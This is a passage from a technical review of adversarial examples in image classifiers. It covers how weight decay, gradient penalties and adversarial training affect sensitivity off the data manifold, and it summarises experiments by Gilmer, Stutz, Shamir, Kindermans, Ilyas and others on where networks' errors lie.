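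Reducing 0.94 to 0.036 takes about 3,300 steps if $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, and about 66,000 with a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005. A weak penalty and a short training run can therefore leave much of the initial gradient in place.

A further consequence covers steps of any length. Because $x_0$ has no orthogonal part and $z$ has no part along the subspace,

$$N(x_0+z) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\; w_i\cdot x_0 + \hat w_i\cdot z).$$

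If we multiply every $\hat w_i$ by 0.1 and leave the rest of the network unchanged, a step $z$ has the effect that $0.1z$ had before. Every orthogonal adversarial example is therefore ten times further away, just as the vertical distance in the two-weight example rose from 0.5 to 5. In this setting, weight decay affects the network's behaviour even far from the data. However, it does so only at points reached by a purely orthogonal move, and a noise image usually differs from a photograph along the subspace as well.

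### The two parts of the gradient penalty

Weight decay can remove the leftover weights because the loss does nothing to hold them in place. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make a similar argument about the gradient penalty, without restricting it to a particular network. They split the squared gradient into its tangent and orthogonal parts, which turns the training objective into

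$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L + \lambda\|\nabla_{\parallel} f\|^2}_{\text{on-manifold}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla_{\perp} f\|^2}_{\text{off-manifold}}\Big].$$

Along the manifold, the penalty conflicts with the loss. To separate cats from dogs, the output has to change somewhere between the cat photographs and the dog photographs, and the penalty discourages that change. The loss doesn't oppose the off-manifold part of the penalty, because it is measured only on the data. As $\lambda$ rises, sensitivity off the manifold should therefore fall first, and accuracy should suffer only once the penalty flattens the function along the manifold too. Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction.

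The argument is exact for a linear model on a flat subspace. The gradient of $f(x)=w\cdot x$ is $w$, so the gradient penalty is the same as weight decay, and the best weights are a combination of the training inputs, with no part orthogonal to the subspace. In a deep network, however, the same weights determine the gradient both along the data manifold and orthogonal to it. Reducing the orthogonal part may disturb the fit on the data, and the architecture may not allow the two parts to vary separately. Srinivas and colleagues assume that it does, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for what they observe.

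The directions in which reducing sensitivity conflicts with accuracy also differ somewhat from the directions tangent to the manifold. The grass behind a dog can change while the image stays on the manifold of natural photographs, but if the background is unrelated to the label, a classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative parts of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each label, has gradients only along the signal. A gradient penalty could therefore reduce some on-manifold sensitivity without reducing accuracy as well.

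They also prove that two ways of describing a model's behaviour near the data are equivalent. One is relative off-manifold robustness. Add random noise $u$ to an input, then add only its orthogonal part $u_\perp$, and compare the average squared changes in the output:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_\perp)-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2}.$$

The other description is how closely the gradient follows the manifold, measured by the share of its squared length that is orthogonal to the manifold, $\|\nabla_\perp f\|^2/\|\nabla f\|^2$. Very small noise $u$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If only the orthogonal part of the noise is added, the average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_\perp f\|^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$, so the two measures coincide.

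In the two-weight example, $\rho$ is $16/20 = 0.8$ for weights $(2, 4)$ and $0.16/4.16 = 0.04$ for weights $(2, 0.4)$. A low $\rho$ does not by itself make a classifier robust. Weights $(200, 4)$ give a tiny $\rho$, but a vertical step changes the output just as much as it does with $(2, 4)$. In high dimensions, chance alone makes $\rho$ large. A gradient with a random direction in the 784-dimensional example would have $\rho$ near $700/784 = 0.89$. The equivalence holds only in the limit of vanishing noise. Extending it to steps of a useful size requires assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves, since a long orthogonal step from one photograph might land near another.

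### How little the training balls cover

Adversarial training searches for errors only within $\varepsilon$ of each training point, but a robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube around the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* that the $\varepsilon$-balls around the training points fill very little of this tube when the codimension is high.

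The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Likewise, most of the tube lies almost $\varepsilon$ away from the manifold. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a training point reaches that far out only almost directly above its centre, so it misses most of the space between training points. For $n$ points on a manifold $\mathcal M$ with intrinsic dimension $k$ and codimension $c$, the share of the tube that the balls cover is at most of the order of

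$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{c}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\varepsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M)}.$$

For example, in one of their artificial datasets, each of two classes is a flat square with sides of length 20, the squares lie 2 apart, and the training points form a grid with spacing $\sqrt2$. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover the squares completely. But if we compare volumes and ignore the edges, the balls cover at most 26% of the tube at codimension 10, and at most 0.6% at codimension 500.

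Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let $r$ be half the gap between the classes. They model adversarial training as a method that is correct within $r$ of every training point and may give any label elsewhere. They prove that this method is correct throughout the tube if every point on the manifold has a training point within $r-\varepsilon$. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, a training point within $2(r-\varepsilon)$ is enough, because every point in the tube is then at most $2r-\varepsilon$ from a training point of its own class and at least $2r-\varepsilon$ from the other class. For two parallel flat pieces, they prove that the modelled method needs more training points than the nearest-neighbour classifier by a factor of at least the order of $2^{k/2}$, or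 roughly a thousand at $k=20$.

The assumption that the classifier may do anything outside the balls is very pessimistic. In the two-weight example, adversarial training on two points corrects the boundary across the whole plane. A neural network also extends what it learned in the balls to the space around them. On the flat squares, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with 100 hidden neurons and averaged their accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. With ordinary adversarial training, this average was 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500, where the balls fill less than 1% of the tube. The drop is consistent with the theorem, but it is far smaller than the drop in coverage.

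They instead let the attacker search the Voronoi cell of each training point, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. When the sample is dense, these cells are long in the directions orthogonal to the manifold and narrow along it. Together the cells cover the whole tube and adapt to the local gap between classes, so no one has to choose $\varepsilon$. In practice, the algorithm checks only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes, because moving towards examples with the same label does no harm. For $L_\infty$ attacks, the search stops when its next step would leave the cell.

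On the flat squares, Voronoi training scored 0.99 at codimension 10 and 0.92 at codimension 500. On MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, it kept 76.3% accuracy, against 2.6% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with a budget of 0.3. The smaller training budget explains part of that gap. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell repeated ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 0.4, it scored 0.76 on average, against 0.81 for Voronoi training. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images but more accurate under large perturbations. They tested only two fairly simple attacks, the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, so stronger attacks might lower all of these numbers.

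Voronoi cells also extend to inputs far from the data. Taken literally, the method would train the network to give every noise image the label of the nearest training image, although noise has no correct label. The search starts at a training image and takes a limited number of steps, so it probably never reaches these inputs.

### Curvature and small variances

The proof about leftover weights relies mainly on the data being flat. It concerns directions orthogonal to every training input, but on a curved manifold, a direction can be orthogonal to the surface at one image while other images have large components along it. The black strips with one white pixel, for instance, have intrinsic dimension 1 but span all 64 dimensions of their space, so gradient descent adjusts the weights in every direction. MNIST does have unused directions, since some pixels near the border are black in every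 image. Colour photographs have few or none, because camera noise alone makes every pixel vary.

Melamed and colleagues pose the case of curved manifolds as an open problem. Huang (2026) studies compact curved manifolds in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, but describes the geometry of a given classifier's weak points, not how a training algorithm affects them.

Directions with little variance are more realistic than directions with none. In a linear model, gradient descent learns along a direction at a speed roughly proportional to the data's variance along it. For CIFAR-10, the 216 main directions have on average about 250 times the variance of the other 2,856. Leftover weights in those 2,856 directions would therefore still change, but slowly.

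Slow learning can also cause the opposite problem, in which the weights off the manifold are too small. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) count high-variance directions as on-manifold and low-variance directions as off-manifold. In their example of classifying birds and insects, wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires checking for a beak, which varies little. Gradient descent fits the weight on wing length quickly and the weight on beaks slowly, so the classifier can reach perfect accuracy while its boundary still runs close to many examples.

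The proofs of the difference in speed cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks with uniformly distributed data. In the accompanying experiments, much longer training made networks more robust, as did second-order methods, which adjust each step to the curvature of the loss. Weight decay would probably not help here, because it holds back the weights that need to grow.

### Deeper networks and other optimisers

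Part of the argument for training only the first layer also holds when later layers are trained. In any network that starts by multiplying the input by a weight matrix, the gradient for each row of that matrix is a linear combination of the training inputs, however many layers follow and whether or not they also learn. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, state that gradient descent therefore leaves weights unchanged along directions the training inputs do not use, while decoupled weight decay multiplies them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. The numerical bounds of Melamed and colleagues do not carry over, because the later layers affect how strongly these leftover weights act on the output. However, Melamed and colleagues saw the same tilted boundaries in small experiments where every layer learned.

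The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filter to every patch of the image, so the filter's gradients are combinations of patches. A 3 by 3 colour patch has only 27 values, and photographs contain patches that vary in all 27 directions. A filter of that size therefore has no unused directions, even if the images as a whole leave some directions unused.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If all the data lie on the line through the origin and $(1, 0.5)$, every ordinary gradient points along that line, but Adam's first step points along $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The part of the weights orthogonal to the line then changes, even though the data contain no information about it.

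*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof that weight decay works for deep networks without ReLUs. The networks reconstruct a signal of dimension $d$ from $m < d$ measurements, where all the signals lie in an unknown subspace of dimension $s$. Each layer is a matrix, and all the layers are trained from a standard random initialisation. The proof is difficult because weight decay shrinks every layer at once and might destroy the fit before removing the unwanted part.

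Laus and colleagues prove that this does not happen if the hidden layers are wide enough. The reconstruction error first falls quickly to a level set by the penalty, then stays near that level while the part of the network that acts on directions orthogonal to the data shrinks. This second phase takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, up to a factor that depends on the width. A smaller penalty therefore gives a more accurate reconstruction but needs longer training.

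The proof also covers the response to noisy measurements. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the unavoidable error with weight decay is of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{s}$. Without it, the error of a network that fits the training data closely is at least of the order of

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d(m-s)}{m}}-\sqrt{s}\right).$$

Ignoring the unspecified constants, these are $2.2\sigma$ and $11.5\sigma$ for $d=200$, $m=100$ and $s=5$. The theorem gives no useful bound when the data lie only approximately on a subspace, as images normally do. Laus and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a simulation with a ReLU network and three separate subspaces, but left the proof for such networks to future work.

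### Weights that training puts there

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights cannot explain the weaknesses of a network that has trained to convergence. Under the logistic loss, the useful weights grow without limit, so the leftover weights eventually become negligible by comparison. This is correct, but it can take an extremely long time. In the two-weight example without weight decay, $w_1$ grows like the logarithm of the training time. For the boundary to become as upright as it is with weights $(2, 0.4)$, $w_1$ must reach 20, which takes about 5 billion steps of size 0.1. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights can still matter in practice.

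Haldar and colleagues propose another cause, which remains at convergence. In their model, each class consists of clusters, and each cluster lies on its own flat piece, shifted by a small random offset in all directions. The network learns to use these offsets because they identify an input's cluster, even though they carry no information about variation within it. The paper proves this for two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers learn, assuming nearly orthogonal cluster centres. As the number of off-manifold directions grows, the $L_\infty$ size of an off-manifold attack sufficient to change the prediction goes to zero, while the bound on its $L_2$ size levels off.

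A variation on the two-weight example gives each point 10,000 extra coordinates, all equal to 0.01 for the label $+1$ and $-0.01$ for the label $-1$. The linear classifier with the largest $L_2$ margin then has weights proportional to $(1, 0.01, \dots, 0.01)$. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate has to move it by 2 to reach the boundary, while one who changes only the extra coordinates has to move each by 0.02, because the 10,000 small effects add up. The second change also has an $L_2$ length of 2, so it is small only in the $L_\infty$ sense.

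Weight decay does not help here, because this classifier already has the smallest weights that achieve its margin. A further penalty scales them all down together without moving the boundary. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, weight decay and small initial weights made networks only slightly more robust.

$L_\infty$ adversarial training, by contrast, solves the problem in this example. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, an attacker can more than cancel the 0.01 in each extra coordinate, so any weight on those coordinates lowers the worst-case margin. Training pushes these weights to zero and keeps the weight on the first coordinate, where the attacker can remove only 0.05 of 1. With $\varepsilon$ below 0.01, the extra coordinates would still be useful and their weights would remain. Weight decay is thus enough to remove weights that training never touched, but removing weights that training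 produced may require adversarial training with a large enough $\varepsilon$.

Haldar and colleagues give only an informal argument that adversarial training closes the gap for neural networks. They describe it as ordinary training on the balls around the data points, which have the full dimension of the space and so leave no direction unused. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's covering bound shows why this may need a great many examples, and Haldar and colleagues also expect the larger space to require more data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses adversarial training directly, for structured artificial data. Its proof tracks how each neuron's weights develop along a fixed set of feature directions and in the space orthogonal to them. Those features are straight lines in the input space, so the proof does not cover the curvature of real image data.

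## Experiments that separate steps along the data from steps off it

The proofs about leftover weights suggest that an ordinarily trained network makes errors just off the data manifold, but they mostly cover flat data and simple networks. For real images, researchers have to look for the errors by experiment. By 2018 several groups had designed defences on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested that assumption on artificial data and found errors on the manifold itself. Researchers have since disagreed about where ordinary networks make errors and why.

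### Restricting an attack

Projected gradient descent moves an input in whichever direction raises the loss fastest. To keep the attack on the manifold, a researcher projects the gradient onto the tangent space in each round and discards the rest. An off-manifold attack discards the tangent part instead. The researcher then compares how far, on average, each attack has to move the input before the model's label changes.

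Close to an image, the network is roughly linear. Suppose the score of the correct label leads the runner-up by $m$, and the gradient of that lead is $g$. The three distances are then

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|}\ \text{(unrestricted)},\qquad \frac{m}{\|g_{\parallel}\|}\ \text{(on-manifold)},\qquad \frac{m}{\|g_{\perp}\|}\ \text{(off-manifold)}.$$

For the two-weight classifier with weights $(2, 4)$, they are 0.45, 1 and 0.5.

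These distances should be compared with a baseline in which the network is equally sensitive in every direction. With $n$ input coordinates and intrinsic dimension $k$, a gradient with a random direction has only about $k/n$ of its squared length along the manifold, so an on-manifold attack has to go about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far as an unrestricted one. Only a ratio of distances well above $\sqrt{n/k}$ would mean that the network is especially sensitive off the manifold.

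### Errors between two spheres

In the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. After every step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so it stays on its sphere and the correct label cannot change.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

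Errors can be this rare and this close because of how volume behaves in high dimensions. Suppose a network misclassifies only a cap around the north pole covering 1% of the unit sphere. In three dimensions the cap starts at height 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height is typically about $1/\sqrt{500} = 0.045$, so a 1% cap starts at height 0.10, and a typical point is only about 0.1 away from it. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors farthest away on average. Gilmer and colleagues use this result to show that, for a network with accuracy $p$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$. At one error in ten million this is about 0.23, so the network's average distance of 0.18 was not much worse than the best possible.

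They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It assigns an input to the inner sphere if $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input, and it is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. Suppose half of the $\alpha_i$ are 0.5 and half are 1.1, all outside that range. On the inner sphere the $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ is a weighted average of 0.5 and 1.1. For a random point this average is very close to 0.8, and the network classifies the point correctly. An error requires 83% of the squared length to fall on the second half of the coordinates, about ten standard deviations from the usual 50%. An attacker can reach such a point by moving the input about 0.36.

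After training on a million points, well over half of this network's 500 coefficients were out of range, but random sampling found no errors. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in range.

The result refutes the idea that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold. It is weak evidence of how often they do so for images, because each sphere has intrinsic dimension 499 and codimension 1, so only one direction leads off it, whereas thousands lead off the manifold of CIFAR-10 images. Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether their bound could hold for handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of only 1.3. A small error rate on MNIST therefore does not force errors to be this close.

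### Two kinds of error in small images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for both kinds of error in images. They made a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces). For these three, they trained a generator for each class, which is a network that turns a short code into an image. Their on-manifold attack alters the code and passes it through the generator, so it follows the curved manifold rather than a flat tangent space.

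For ordinary adversarial examples of letters, a search for the nearest point on the manifold almost always returned the original image, so the attack had left the manifold almost orthogonally. Even a random perturbation would be nearly orthogonal, though, because with the font fixed, a letter can vary in only about 6 directions out of 784.

On-manifold errors existed too, though they were harder to find. One on-manifold attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

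The more informative test varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a test set reveals. Training on them should then improve ordinary accuracy, and it did. The gain was large for the letters, especially with few training images, but smaller for EMNIST, and it mostly disappeared for Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was a poorer approximation. The gain returned when they replaced the generator with worst-case shifts, rotations and similar transformations.

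For faces, the generator was bad enough that most of the supposedly on-manifold examples did not look realistic. An unrealistic face is not on the manifold of photographs, so some of the face errors counted as on-manifold were probably off-manifold.

### Restricted attacks on photographs

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared the distances directly. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Slightly changing one number in the code and rebuilding the image gives one direction in image space, and the directions for all the numbers together give an estimate of the tangent space. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet.

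The table gives the average distances as multiples of the unrestricted distance. The "random gradient" columns follow from the baseline formula.

| Dataset | On-manifold, measured | On-manifold, random gradient | Off-manifold, measured | Off-manifold, random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.64 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.23 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 5.70 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

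An attack barred from moving along the estimated manifold has to go barely farther than an unrestricted one, whereas an attack confined to the manifold has to go about four to six times as far. The nearest errors of these networks are therefore off the estimated manifold. But the ratios are also close to what would result from a gradient that favoured neither on-manifold nor off-manifold directions. On MNIST, the network was more sensitive along a typical on-manifold direction than along a typical off-manifold one. Shamir and colleagues calculated the same baseline and suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can handle it. Only the CIFAR-10 ratio is above the baseline, and it is probably somewhat too high because the on-manifold attack moved in steps of 1.2 to cover an average distance of 1.87.

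On-manifold attacks changed a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object.

The main weakness is the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ distance between the rebuilt image and the original was 7.9, more than four times the length of the on-manifold attack. On ImageNet it was 38.8, about 46 times the length of the attack. The estimated tangent space belongs to the rebuilt image, so it may be rather different from the true tangent space at the original. Autoencoders also tend to lose fine texture. If texture varies naturally between photographs, changing it is a step along the true manifold, but this experiment counts it as a step off. The codes are longer than most estimates of the intrinsic dimension, and Shamir and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated it. Even with too many directions,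 the estimated tangent space could still miss some of the true ones.

On ImageNet, the on-manifold attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.85. Spread over 150,528 values, that is about half of one 8-bit brightness step per value, which is too small for anyone to see. If the estimated manifold were accurate, invisible changes along it would also cause errors in ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although the nearest errors would lie off it.

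### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain their results by describing how the decision boundary forms. They picture the images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with alternating patches of cats and guacamole. A classifier could separate the patches with vertical walls, but in simulations with a small network, the boundary became a nearly horizontal surface close to the sheet, dipping slightly below the cats and rising slightly above the guacamole.

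They propose that training reaches this state in two phases. The boundary starts at a random orientation. Wherever an example is on the wrong side, training pushes the boundary towards it, mostly at right angles to the sheet, until the boundary "clings" to the sheet everywhere. Training then makes shallow dimples that put each example on its correct side. This is easier if the network's output changes steeply with height. If it changes by 100 per unit of height, a dimple 0.05 deep is enough for an output of 5, whereas a slope of 10 would require a depth of 0.5. But the steeper slope also puts an adversarial example just 0.05 away.

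This differs from the explanation by leftover weights, which training never changes. In the simulations, training can change the vertical slope because every input's third coordinate is 0.5. If the sheet were at height 0, the first layer's weights on that coordinate would be leftover weights. It is unclear which case is closer to real photographs.

The evidence is weaker for real images. Shamir and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training and found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits their prediction that the boundary moves closer, but does not show that it runs parallel to the manifold. The baseline ratios are also little evidence that training makes a network unusually steep off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues' further claim that adversarial training merely deepens the dimples depends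 on evidence from robustly trained models.

### Curves with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, did not need to estimate the manifold. Their images show a single curve, and the task is to decide whether it crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 random numbers and can compute the correct label, so the attack can follow the manifold exactly. They recompute the label after each attack, so a changed prediction does not count as an error if the curve has started to cross itself.

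They object that the two earlier studies with known manifolds placed the classes on separate pieces. No path along the manifold led from one class to the other, so nobody could test whether an error was close to the true boundary between them. Curves can change gradually from one class to the other, so the distance to the point where the true label changes measures how hard an image is.

They trained a standard 34-layer network on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels. Its accuracy under each kind of test was as follows:

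| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| On-manifold attack, at the most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack, $L_2$ budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack, network trained with noise | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the manifold eliminated over 90% of the errors. The sizes of the two attacks are not directly comparable, because one measures changes to the 1,200 numbers and the other measures changes to pixels. But making the on-manifold attack larger did not make it more effective, because large changes often turned the curve into an easier one.

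The last row tests whether the errors come from leaving the manifold. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a typical length of 4.8 to the training images, which thickens the manifold so that a step of 0.15 no longer leaves it, and most of the errors disappeared.

The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on hard images. About 53% of the images the network ordinarily misclassified were within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as the ordinary mistakes. Errors from the pixel attack were spread over easy and hard images alike. Errors near the boundary are "excusable" in the title's sense because a person might also hesitate over a loop that barely closes, but not over the obvious crossings that the network got wrong under the pixel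 attack.

Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 adds pixels without adding new ways for a curve to vary, so it raises the codimension. As the codimension argument predicts, accuracy under the on-manifold attack rose to 98.62%, while the network trained without noise became more vulnerable to pixel attacks.

These results resolve much of the earlier dispute. Errors on the manifold exist, as Gilmer and colleagues found, but become rarer with more data, as Stutz and colleagues found. Errors just off the manifold can remain common even with 66 million training images. How far this extends to photographs is uncertain. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many images as ImageNet, with perfect labels, and note that training with noise had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

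### Predictive features

The main rival explanation is that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y = \pm1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

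$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A feature can be useful without being robust. One example is a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using this texture, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice.

Their best-known experiment tests whether such features are enough to learn from:

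1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image as the target class. A picture that plainly shows a cat may now have the label "dog".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unmodified images with correct labels.

The training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than chance on normal images. Ilyas and colleagues ran one version with random target classes and another in which the original class determined the target, so that, for example, every cat image had "dog" as its target.

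| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test because everything visible in its training images points to a wrong class, so a classifier that learned from visible shapes would do worse than chance. With random targets, a little visible information can leak into the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

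The explanation also covers transfer, in which an adversarial example for one network often fools another. If two networks learn the same faint features, the same perturbation should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation of the same experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\varepsilon$ below each cat and $\varepsilon$ above each guacamole. The attack moves cats down and guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$, and the experiment swaps their labels. If the new network's boundary also keeps a distance of $\varepsilon$ from its training examples, it has to pass $\varepsilon$ above the lowered cats, which is $\varepsilon$ below where they started. By the same reasoning, it passes $\varepsilon$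 above the original guacamole. The second boundary is therefore where the first one was, and the new network classifies the original images correctly. The argument doesn't require the vertical direction to carry information about natural images.

Shamir and colleagues only sketch this argument, for two classes, and they list transfer as their main unsolved problem. They regard the two explanations as complementary and suggest that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features.

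Restricted attacks cannot distinguish between them. Suppose an image has two independent features. The first averages $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.05$ for dogs and $-0.05$ for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is equally informative. For normally distributed features, the best linear classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. To reach the decision boundary from an average dog, an attacker has to move the first feature by 2 or the second by 0.1. An autoencoder would probably drop the second feature because it varies so little. The experiment would then show nearby errors off the estimated manifold and distant errors on it, even though both features are real properties of dogs.

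Some evidence suggests that neither explanation is complete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so not every adversarial example depends on predictive features. Kindermans and Staats planted no faint clues in their curves, and the pixel attack still succeeded on most of them, though a network might have found some clues anyway, for example in the spacing of the dots that make up a curve. On the other hand, if unused directions were the whole problem, removing low-variance dimensions with PCA should make a network robust, but Haldar and colleagues note in their paper on slow learning that this has not worked as expected.

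Haldar and colleagues' explanation conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who think networks rely too much on subtle features. Haldar and colleagues think networks have not yet learned to rely on them enough, and that longer ordinary training should help. They report about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ after 4,000 passes through the data, more than the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network. This is hard to believe without a stronger test. They attacked only with projected gradient descent, and when a network's loss is almost zero, the gradient may be too small for that attack to follow.

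### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, investigate superposition as a possible cause of adversarial examples. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If few features are active at a time, the overlaps add up to a small error that the network can suppress with a threshold. But an attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

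They tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When each feature was active less often, the network used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the toy network, superposition and robustness therefore affect each other.

In ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in such a network directly. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features, and took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. Networks with stronger adversarial training had lower errors. Gorton and Lewis could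 think of no other reason for this, but activations that vary in fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild. In a separate test, projected gradient descent raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, which fits the idea of many small activations adding up. The single-step attack hardly changed the number there.

Superposition is compatible with both of the other explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations contain mixtures of individually useful features. Such a mixture may also be off the manifold. In the toy network's sparsest setting, a normal input has about 10 of its 100 features active, so the data lie on a union of low-dimensional subspaces. A perturbation that activates dozens of other features leaves all the subspaces that normal inputs usually occupy, because that combination of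 features almost never occurs in the data, even though each feature does.

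## Experiments on robustly trained models near the data

The experiments so far mostly attacked networks with ordinary training. To see what robust training changes, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with noisy inputs and with $L_2$ adversarial training. They tried each method at a range of strengths, with ten random seeds, and tested every network as follows:

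1. Use an autoencoder with a 128-number code to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image.
2. Draw random noise and keep either its tangent part or its orthogonal part, at a fixed length.
3. Add the noise to the image and measure the straight-line distance between the network's outputs before and after.

### Three regimes

With little or no regularisation, off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise did. As regularisation increased, the effect of off-manifold noise fell steadily, while the effect of on-manifold noise stayed roughly level. Srinivas and colleagues call this stage weak robustness.

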